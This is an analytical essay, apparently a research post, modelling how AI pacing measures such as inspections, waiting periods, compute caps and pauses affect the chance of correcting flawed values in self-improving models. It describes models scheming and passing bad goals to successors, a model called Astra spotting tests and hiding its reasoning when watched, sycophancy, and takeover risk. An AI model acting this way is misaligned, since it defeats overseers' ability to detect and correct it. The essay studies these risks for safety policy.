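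Some evidence supports this view. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, the students returned close to the level of the original models, even though the training data wasn't specifically about safety. Misaligned teachers, by contrast, had only partly corrupted their students. The researchers suggest that this difference may come from the models' extensive earlier safety training, in which case it may not hold for a model whose early training was flawed. Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Opus 4.8 is also encouraging, since a less capable model improved a more capable one.

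Whether good models win out depends on two rates. Suppose a sound model has a chance *u* of producing a flawed successor, and a flawed model has a chance *v* of producing a sound one. In the long run, the share of flawed models settles at

*u* / (*u* + *v*).

If *u* is 5% and *v* is 50%, about 9% of models are flawed at any time. If *v* is also 5%, half of them are. If *v* is zero, every line of models eventually becomes flawed, about half of them within 14 generations.

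The optimistic view depends on *v* staying well above zero, which is doubtful for the most serious flaws. A model protecting a bad goal won't try to remove it from its successor. A well-meaning model can also fail to remove a flaw if nobody knows what to look for. As a partial remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations.

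Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each model helps people align the next. It requires that the first model not be scheming (secretly working against its developers) and that each model be only slightly more capable than the last. A slower pace makes the plan safer only if it gives people longer to examine the first model or leads to smaller steps, rather than the same large jumps made less often.

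Conitzer doubts that people could hand over this work safely. In the past two years, leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated, and he thinks people need to stay involved to judge such surprises well. If people step back once the process is running, they lose the chance to correct a flawed value at the handover, and a slower pace afterwards would not restore it.

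### Which deadline comes first?

If a flaw becomes uncorrectable after *n* model generations, *k* capability doublings or *T* months, whichever comes first, then

correction window = the smallest of *ng*, *kd* and *T*,

where *g* is the number of months between generations and *d* is the number of months per doubling. Nobody knows *n*, *k* or *T*, but made-up values show how they interact. The table assumes limits of four generations, three doublings of task length and 24 months.

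| Pace | Four generations | Three doublings | Fixed date | Correction window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New generation every 3 months, doubling every 4 | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half the pace, new generation every 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Half the pace, new generation still every 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months |
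| A quarter of the pace, new generation every 12 months | 48 months | 48 months | 24 months | 24 months |

Halving the pace doubles the window in the second row but adds no time in the third, because the developer releases smaller improvements just as often and an inherited flaw has as many chances to spread as before. This conflicts with the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, which benefits from small steps. A developer could avoid the conflict by starting each small step from a clean base rather than from the previous generation's weights. In the bottom row, the organisation's dependence on the system sets the limit, and slowing down further would gain no time unless the organisation also practised working without it.

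## How many checkpoints fit into one doubling of capability?

To correct a flaw before the window closes, people first have to find it, and finding a subtle flaw usually takes a deliberate inspection. A slower pace should allow more inspections per doubling. How much this helps depends on how often inspections happen, how likely each one is to find the flaw, and whether anyone can act on the result.

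### What makes an inspection a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is an inspection at which people could find a flaw and stop or change the model before development continues. The inspectors need enough access to see the flaw, enough time to look for it, and either the power to halt development or quick contact with someone who can. Inspections that lack any of these may still be useful, but they don't count as checkpoints here.

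METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, shortly before the model's release in September 2026, was useful, but it was not a checkpoint for flawed values. METR (2026) had access to the model only through the API that customers use, and ran five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment.

Outside inspectors rarely have the power to stop a training run or a release. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks outside evaluators of frontier models should meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. None of these lets an evaluator stop a training run. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests some models before release, can't block a release either. Thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier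 Essay* that third-party testing is already normal among the major developers, but that this doesn't make the tests binding.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that might give outside evaluators the power to halt a company's work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes testing and auditing among five principles for the legislation, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that governments would be able to block models they deemed unsafe. Without such a law, an outside evaluator has to persuade the company to act, which adds to detection lag. People inside a company can have the power to halt and not use it, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let the cybersecurity test continue on 27 June.

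### How long real inspections take

The Opus 5.5 test lasted ten business days. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have taken longer. METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and published the review 29 days after the date of the version it assessed. A second review, of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, took 52 days. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), work officially began on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered the final text on 27 April.

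METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic was the longest of the four. Infobae dates it from 12 August to 29 October, which is 78 days.

| METR's inspection | Time taken | Doublings if task length doubles every 4 months | Doublings if it doubles every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Opus 5.5 before release | 10 business days | 0.1 | 1 |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 29 days | 0.2 | 2 |
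| Review of the argument about automated research | 52 days | 0.4 | 4 |
| Assessment at Anthropic | 78 days | 0.6 | 6 |

At the four-month pace Anthropic reports, all of these inspections fit within one doubling. If the doubling time is instead 2.1 months, the longest took 1.2 doublings. Two new internal models probably finished training while METR was still working, since The Indian Express dates one to August or September and the other to September or October. On 5 November, METR published its verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. It found that those models might already have crossed a warning threshold, but by then Anthropic had improved on them.

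Developers' own tests before a release can be faster, but they are of little use once models score too well for the results to be informative. By the time of Opus 4.6, this had happened with most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50%. Five people at first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually.

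METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was reassured partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. That is reasonable evidence, but it takes months to collect and exists only for released models. If frontier capability doubled every two weeks, it would double several times before anyone could collect this evidence.

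### What embedded evaluators would change

Most outside inspectors leave after one inspection. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's September proposal that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would help assess both the training process and the finished models, and would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

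Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The arrangement is separate from METR's 11-week assessment, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says began well before it. In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not. Under the new arrangement, it can only require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

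An embedded team would probably add correction time mainly by inspecting more often. A visiting team has to negotiate access, learn how the company works and request data each time. An embedded team has already done most of this, so it can inspect models every month, including those still in training. Better access may also help the team find flaws that repeated conversations with the model would miss, as it did in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran.

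Embedded evaluators could also speed up escalation. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have brought the early warning signs there to its leaders' attention sooner, but couldn't have stopped the tests.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Thezvi thinks the companies have not given full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to hide. CNA reports that experts also worry about the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them.

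### A simple model of repeated checks

A simple probability model can show how the pace of AI progress interacts with the frequency and quality of checks. The model is illustrative, because nobody has measured its inputs at a real developer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that little data exists even on the simpler question of how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They suggest that companies look back at how effective their oversight was, but rank this among the most laborious of their proposed measurements.

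The *catch rate*, *p*, is the chance that one checkpoint finds a flaw that current methods are able to find. Suppose checkpoints happen every *c* months and a flaw arises at a random moment between two of them. The next checkpoint comes *c*/2 months later on average. Finding the flaw takes 1/*p* checkpoints on average, so there are 1/*p* − 1 further intervals to wait after the first one. The mean wait is therefore

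*c*/2 + *c*(1/*p* − 1) = *c*(1/*p* − 1/2).

With monthly checks and a catch rate of 0.3, this comes to 2.8 months. Doubling the frequency of checks halves the wait.

Some flaws are invisible to every current method. The *blind share*, *q*, is the share of flaws that no inspection would find, however often people repeated it. A findable flaw gets past one check with probability 1 − *p*, and past *n* independent checks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A blind flaw gets past all of them. If nobody knows which kind a flaw is, the chance that it survives *n* checks is

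*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*.

More checks shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged, so survival never falls below *q*.

### One flaw in a slow and a fast takeoff

Suppose a flaw arises at the start of a doubling of task length and later models inherit it. Suppose also that the developer checks monthly with a catch rate of 0.3, the blind share is 0.2, and a repair takes one month. The blind share is a guess, but the catch rate is at least plausible, since the AI agents in AuditBench did slightly better than that through conversation alone.

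| Doubling time of task length | Checks per doubling | Chance that the flaw goes unfound for one doubling | Mean time to correct a findable flaw | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 21% | 3.8 months | 0.3 |
| 3 months | 3 | 47% | 3.8 months | 1.3 |
| 2 weeks | 0.5 | 88% | 3.8 months | about 8 |

The 12-month pace is slower than any that Anthropic reports. The 3-month pace is close to current estimates, and the two-week pace is close to Forethought's scenario of ten years of progress in one year. At the two-week pace, only half of the doublings contain a monthly check, so the chance of catching a findable flaw within a given doubling is 15% rather than 30%.

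Correcting a findable flaw takes 3.8 months at every pace. In that time, task length grows by about a quarter at the slow pace, by a factor of 2.4 at the middle pace, and by a factor of roughly 200 at the two-week pace. The repaired model is still close to the frontier only at the slow pace.

In the fast case, even finding the flaw at the first check is of limited use, because capability doubles twice more during the month-long repair. The percentages in the table therefore understate the difference between the paces, because they count a flaw as caught once someone finds it.

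### When extra time helps and when better methods help more

The same formula gives the chance of survival at other paces. The last two columns change one assumption each.

| Doubling time of task length | Monthly checks | Monthly checks, blind share halved to 0.1 | Two checks per doubling, blind share 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 88% | 87% | 59% |
| 3 months | 47% | 41% | 59% |
| 6 months | 29% | 21% | 59% |
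| 12 months | 21% | 11% | 59% |
| 24 months | 20% | 10% | 59% |

Slowing from a 3-month doubling to a 6-month one cuts flaw survival from 47% to 29%. Slowing from 12 months to 24 adds four times as much calendar time but cuts survival only from 21% to 20%. With a 12-month doubling, the developer already finds nearly every flaw its inspections can detect, so it spends the extra year repeating inspections that can't find the rest.

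Better methods, by contrast, help more when the pace is slower. At the 12-month pace, halving the blind share brings survival down to 11%, a much bigger gain than doubling the time. At the 3-month pace, it brings survival down only to 41%, compared with 29% from slowing to 6 months, because most of the flaws a developer misses with three checks per doubling are ones it knows how to find.

The last column assumes that each new version of a model triggers a check and that there are two versions per doubling. Survival is then 59% at any pace, because slowing the models also slows the checks. Discovering a findable flaw takes 1.4 doublings on average, which is about 4 months at the 3-month pace and 17 months at the 12-month pace. Slowing down still leaves more time for each repair, but it does not add chances to find the flaw. At the two-week pace, two checks per doubling would work better than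 monthly checks, but each would have to take about a week, and even METR's Opus 5.5 test took twice that long.

This matters because pre-release tests are by definition tied to versions. METR designed the exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone was releasing a model. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and information about how it monitored them. The exercise also covers models that a company uses only internally, which a release test would miss. Under Amodei's proposal, as Common Dreams describes it, companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. That would cover internal models too, but it would still tie checks to models rather than to the calendar.

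The formula also leaves out the time a check takes. Suppose inspections run back to back, each takes 2.6 months, as METR's assessment did, and each examines the models as they stood when it began. Substituting 2.6 for *c* gives a wait of 7.4 months, and the last inspection takes another 2.6 months to produce results. That is about ten months in total, or more than three doublings at the 3-month pace. Several teams running overlapping inspections could shorten this without making any inspection less thorough.

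### Checks that miss the same flaws

The model assumes that a flaw that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. This is probably too optimistic, because repeating the same test on a similar AI model will usually give the same result. In the extreme case, where every check after the first is redundant, survival is 76% no matter how many checks the developer runs.

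A less extreme version divides the findable flaws into two equal groups, easy and hard. Each check has a 0.55 chance of catching any given easy flaw and a 0.05 chance of catching any given hard one, so the average catch rate is still 0.3. The easy flaws disappear quickly, so most of the flaws left for later checks are hard ones.

| Doubling time of task length | Survival if all findable flaws are alike | Survival if half are easy and half hard |
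|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 47% | 58% |
| 6 months | 29% | 50% |
| 12 months | 21% | 42% |
| 24 months | 20% | 32% |

Flaw survival is higher at each of these paces, and the mean wait for a findable flaw rises from 2.8 months to 10.4. But extra time also remains useful for longer. Slowing from 12 months to 24 now cuts survival by ten percentage points instead of one, because hard flaws remain that more searching would eventually find. The claim that extra time is nearly useless beyond a year therefore depends heavily on how uniform the flaws are.

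Training can make checks less independent too. If a developer runs the same tests on successive versions and keeps adjusting the training until the model passes, the final version will pass whether or not its values are sound. Using different methods and teams would help.

### A catch rate that falls

Inspections may also become less effective as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Finding a flawed value is a different task from measuring a capability, but both are harder when a model is too capable for the existing tests, and harder still when it recognises that it is being tested.

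Suppose the catch rate starts at 0.3 and halves with every doubling of task length. Some findable flaws then escape for good, whereas with a constant catch rate developers eventually find them all, and the pace affects only how far AI has advanced by then. If checks stay monthly, the share that escapes is less than 0.1% at the 12-month pace, about 13% at the 3-month pace and about 73% at the two-week pace. A slower pace is therefore more valuable than it would be with a constant catch rate, because it allows more checks while the catch rate is still high.

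The pace of research could also lower the catch rate directly. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap" between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review each month, and time pressure can make reviewers careless. Suppose a team can review a fixed amount of work each month and has a catch rate of 0.3 at the 12-month pace. If there is four times as much to review at the 3-month pace, the catch rate drops to 0.075 and survival rises from 47% to 83%. Slowing to a 6-month doubling would lower survival to 50%, a much larger drop than in the original example.

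However, Chan and colleagues also give reasons why automation might improve oversight. AI systems leave detailed logs, and developers can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. Judging by OpenAI's monitors, the interval between checks can shrink almost to zero for misconduct visible in a single transcript. Monthly checks are more realistic for subtler flaws, which someone has to find by assembling evidence from many transcripts or examining a model's internals.

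### Doublings that shrink

The calculations so far assume that every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *r* is 2 in the earlier acceleration rule, the first doubling takes four months and the fifth takes one, so the number of monthly checks per doubling falls from four to one. The chance that a flaw arising at the start of a doubling survives to the end of it rises from 39% in the first doubling to 76% in the fifth.

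The average correction still takes 3.8 months, which early on is slightly less than one doubling. Under the rule, however, the fifth doubling and all later ones would happen within 3.4 months, so an average correction begun at the start of the fifth would finish after all of them. In reality some limit would stop the process first, but nobody knows after how many doublings. To keep four checks in every doubling, the developer would have to inspect weekly by the fifth, and more often after that.

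## How much delay do waiting periods, compute caps and pauses produce?

Besides inspecting more often to keep up with shrinking doublings, developers and governments could slow the doublings themselves. They could require a wait before a new model is used for research, limit the computing power used for research, require evidence of safety before each step, or pause training. The resulting delay can be very different from the length of the required wait or pause. One forecasting group expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay one milestone by up to five months, but expects a six-week training delay to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

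### What Anthropic has proposed and done

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on 30 November 2026 Amodei called for legislation and announced that Anthropic had postponed a training run. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, but he wants development slow enough to steer safely.

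Two of his five legislative principles deal directly with speed. One would bar a developer that finished a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from using it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, a waiting period that a government agency could extend substantially. The other would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

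Anthropic has taken two smaller steps. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

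### How a waiting period slows research

Research continues during a waiting period, but with the previous model. In *w* days, staff using the old model do work that would take *w*/*s* days with a new model that makes research *s* times as fast. The wait therefore costs them

delay per generation = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*).

A 75-day wait causes a delay of 37.5 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, but only 12.5 days if it speeds research up by a fifth. The delay recurs with every generation, as long as each takes longer to build than the wait lasts. Over four generations that each double the speed of research, the delays add up to 150 days, so a waiting rule can delay a distant milestone by more than the length of a single wait.

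A waiting period also makes the models that do the research lag behind the frontier, by an amount that depends on how fast the frontier is moving.

| Waiting period | Task length of the newest usable model, if task length doubles every 4 months | The same, if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% of the frontier | 73% of the frontier |
| 75 days | 65% | 18% |
| 9 months | 21% | 0.2% |

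The nine-month version comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A. Such a rule has the most effect if takeoff is fast, so people who doubt that self-improvement will speed up much could accept it without giving up much. Developers would usually release models to the public before using them for research, the reverse of current practice. The rule would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor.

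A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. The commenter also thought it would be hard to define when training ends. A developer that keeps adjusting a model for months could argue that the waiting period began long before the last adjustment.

### What the forecasts say

Lifland (2026) estimated the delay from all three measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published on behalf of the same group the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The estimates come from the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which the rate of software improvement depends on human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. They are median delays across a wide range of assumptions.

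The simulation tracks two milestones. At the first, AI matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. At the second, it can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Extra time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.5 to 3 months |
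| Waiting period of 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate | No separate estimate |

The last column bears most directly on correcting flaws during self-improvement, because delaying only the first milestone would just mean a later start. The longer waiting period adds 1.5 to 3 months to the stage after that milestone, enough for at most one more assessment as long as METR's at Anthropic. The 14-day waiting period adds about two weeks, less than the interval between monthly inspections.

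Subtracting one median delay from the other gives only a rough estimate of the extra time. Suppose that in three equally likely cases, a rule delays the first milestone by 0, 2 and 3 months and the second by 4, 2.5 and 9 months. The median delays are 2 and 4 months, a difference of 2. But the gap between the milestones widens by 4, 0.5 and 6 months, so the median widening is 4. The figures in the last column could be wrong by a similar proportion in either direction.

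The estimates for the longer waiting period also rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027, about a month after Amodei proposed it, and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements. The agency could close that loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

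Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and the modest delays support that position. The AI Futures Project favours a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does, so estimates from a group with different views would be useful. Still, the pattern in the project's results is easy to explain without its model, because a recurring wait delays every generation, while postponing a single training run slows research only a little.

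### Why six weeks can shrink to a few days

Anthropic postponed a training run while the rest of its research continued. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Forethought assumes, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 1.3 times as much effective compute (10^(6/52) ≈ 1.3). The model arrives late, but it is better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. The company mainly loses the help that the earlier model would have given its researchers. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

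The potential for this kind of catching up is called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the term for how far leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and rules allowed it. A restriction on training leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if progress can return most of the way to its old path.

Progress could easily speed up after a short pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* considers a six-month halt to large training runs. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt, so a given level of capability costs less to reach by the time it ends. Large training runs are then a better investment and attract more money. Progress becomes faster than it would have been without the halt, but doesn't make up all the lost time.

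Suppose task length doubles every four months and a six-month halt begins just after one doubling. If the next two doublings take two months each because of the overhang, people have eight months instead of four to find flaws in the model that exists when the halt begins, but only two months instead of four to find flaws in the next one. Every model after that arrives two months later than it would have without the halt.

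A slowdown that continues through the most dangerous range of capabilities avoids this problem, because it lengthens the time at each level. But the longer it lasts, the more chips and algorithms improve, so more actors can exceed the permitted level and each has more to gain by doing so. Raising the permitted level gradually would relieve some of this pressure.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's figure of two or three days, because a six-week delay can greatly reduce a company's lead over its rivals while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

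Outsiders have little evidence about the delay itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, listing it as a risk to investors in its share sale prospectus. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The 14-day rule is also hard to check from outside because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, though METR's embedded evaluators might be able to check how it decides.

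### What OpenAI's pauses held back

OpenAI paused some of its work in the summer of 2026 in response to specific dangers. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning and work on Astra and slowed its wider development work, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

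*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) calls OpenAI's decision to hold back its biggest run expensive and admirable. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. It began rolling out Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold ended. The pauses delayed particular training runs by weeks, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much they delayed later levels of capability. They were probably more disruptive than postponing a single pretraining run, because they also affected models that OpenAI was already developing.

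Even after the extra testing, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez reports that about half the time the model could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A few more weeks of testing might make up for the tests the model recognised, but they would not reveal the reasoning it had stopped writing down.

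### Limits on computing power for research

A compute cap limits how much computing power a developer can spend on making models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes an indirect cap, under which companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. They would also have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code. This would discourage them from passing off capability research as safety work, since their competitors would get it free.

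The project assumes that the safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, for an effective total of 10%. If a company had been spending 50% on capability research, its research input would fall fivefold, apart from the contribution of its human staff. In Forethought's model, this would multiply software doubling times by 5^*p*, where *p* reflects how much effort people waste by working in parallel. A four-month doubling would take nine months if *p* is 0.5 and 20 months if *p* is 1. Human researchers would reduce the effect somewhat, but smaller training runs would add to it. Even an increase from four to nine months is much larger than the forecast change from a 60 to 90 day waiting period.

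In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), if computing power grows half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast, so it would double every eight months instead of every four. But the model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments, which rules out a self-improvement loop driven by software alone. If such a loop is possible, slower growth in computing power might restrain it much less.

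The delay from a compute cap depends on which computing power it limits. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts the final training run at only about 10% of the computing power that developers use for research and development. A limit on training runs alone would let them keep searching for better algorithms. The essay therefore recommends a hard cap on all research and development computing power, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop.

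The main drawback of a constant percentage cap is that it adds most of its delay early. In the accelerating loop with *r* at 2, a cap that tripled the length of every doubling would add eight months to the first doubling and two months to the fifth. The AI Futures Project would prefer more of the delay to come later, because later models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. A waiting period has more effect at later stages, and regulators could get a similar effect from a cap by tightening it as models improved.

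### Should rules limit computing power or risk?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under safety-case pacing, a developer could take the next step only if its case was good enough. In the AI Futures Project's version, independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's continuing work, and that risk would have to stay below a limit.

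As an example, the project considers a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of AI permanently taking over. It supposes that regulation could reduce this chance to about 40%, and derives a risk limit of roughly 1% per company per month. With three companies, a 1% monthly risk from each adds up to about 42% over 18 months, but it would reach 60% if regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months. The monthly limit therefore has to fall as the takeoff gets longer, or the total risk will rise.

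Safety-case pacing has a clear advantage over a compute cap when someone finds a flawed value in a model. If a developer catches a model trying to make its successor share its goals, the obvious response is to withdraw that model until there is a fix. Safety-case pacing gives the developer a reason to do this, because continuing to use the model would put the company over its risk limit, whereas a compute cap slows everything and gives no particular reason to withdraw the model. Safety-case pacing also rewards safer designs, even when they are less efficient.

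In August, the AI Futures Project thought that a well-run system of this kind would be the ideal form of regulation, but that it would take longer to prepare and be harder to run. In December, Lifland recommended compute caps instead of making training and deployment depend on safety improvements. The case for caps is that auditors can measure computing power, but nobody can reliably measure the risk of a takeover. Companies would press assessors for favourable judgements, and a government could use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked. A cap would apply to every company equally, and violations would be easier to prove.

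Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because leaving the decision to the companies would be worse. That seems right for flaws that current inspections can find. For flaws that inspections can't find, a safety case adds little delay, because the model would pass and development would continue. A compute cap would slow development in both cases.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers something between the two. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining the point at which automated research becomes severely risky. Past that point, companies would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. In the companion article, Fist and Khan say the evidence is unclear on how much automation will speed up AI progress.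 They want the government to prepare now but are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm.

### Delays before a rule takes effect

A rule that takes effect after takeoff produces no delay. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post estimated that a binding US rule would take four to six years, counting the time to pass legislation, set up an agency and complete 12 to 24 months of rule-making. Even the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the global financial crisis, took about 15 months to pass. Another commenter replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Either way, the January 2027 start date in Lifland's estimates is unrealistic for legislation.

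Companies could act sooner by agreeing to slow down, but Holland & Knight warns that such agreements between competitors may violate US antitrust law, which restricts agreements to limit output or innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Companies can still take unilateral steps such as Anthropic's, but a company that acts alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

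### How far would Chinese developers catch up?

A US slowdown would add little time if Chinese developers took the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in a December 2026 article that they are six or seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American advances to learn from. They benefit from those advances by training on the outputs of American models, adopting techniques that American companies have already proved, and buying training data that has become cheaper.

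If the US slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted completely. Both estimates are uncertain, but they imply that the US could stay ahead despite the delays Lifland expects from a 60 to 90 day waiting period, though not through the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary. He therefore considers an international agreement likely to be essential.

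Holding back public releases would do less damage to the US lead. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies kept each model private for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. But the companies could still use the unreleased models to build better ones, so capability would grow as fast as before.

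## Does extra time help if the capacity to use it is missing?

Extra time helps only if someone uses it to find and repair flaws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that early calls for a pause always raised the question, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought this had changed, because models by then offered plenty of evidence about what can go wrong.

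### Time without capacity

Amodei's question suggests an argument against relying on delay alone:

1. To correct a flawed value, people have to detect it and repair it.
2. Detection and repair take correction capacity.
3. Time does not supply that capacity by itself.
4. So extra time without correction capacity corrects nothing.

In the simplest model, the work done during a delay is capacity multiplied by time. Twelve researchers do twelve researcher-years of work in a year, and doubling either their number or the time doubles the total. With no researchers, the total is zero however long the delay lasts.

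Most flaws probably need detection and repair, but a few may disappear without either. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, traits mostly faded or held steady when each generation started again from the original model. A developer that starts from a clean base for some other reason could therefore remove a flaw it never knew about, but it could not count on this happening again. Delay can also postpone harm without correcting anything, since a flawed model can't do damage before it is built.

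Detecting flaws takes people and tools, but it doesn't always require specialists or advanced equipment. Ordinary users noticed the sycophantic GPT-4o within days. A longer interval between models gives more people more time to run into a model's faults, even if the developer hires no one. This helps with flaws that show up in everyday use, but does little for flaws that a model conceals or that appear only when it is building its successor.

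The weakest premise in the argument that extra time wouldn't help is that capacity wouldn't grow during that time. People can train auditors during an extra month, so the important question is how fast capacity grows.

### How fast capacity grows

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* gives a rough indication of how fast this capacity might grow. The effective altruism community, which has supported much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, so its resources take three to seven years to double. The length of tasks AI can complete grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, and twofold if a slowdown stretches the doubling time to twelve months. Capacity growing by 10–25% a year would fall further behind in both cases, though much more slowly with the slowdown.

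Capacity could grow faster than that. In an early essay on takeoff speeds, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff would make the danger visible to society at large, which might then do hundreds of times as much safety work. Researchers would also have a better idea of what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable, and the two effects would multiply. But they are describing a takeoff that lasts years or decades. The waiting periods that Lifland modelled would add months, which may not be enough for a response on that scale.

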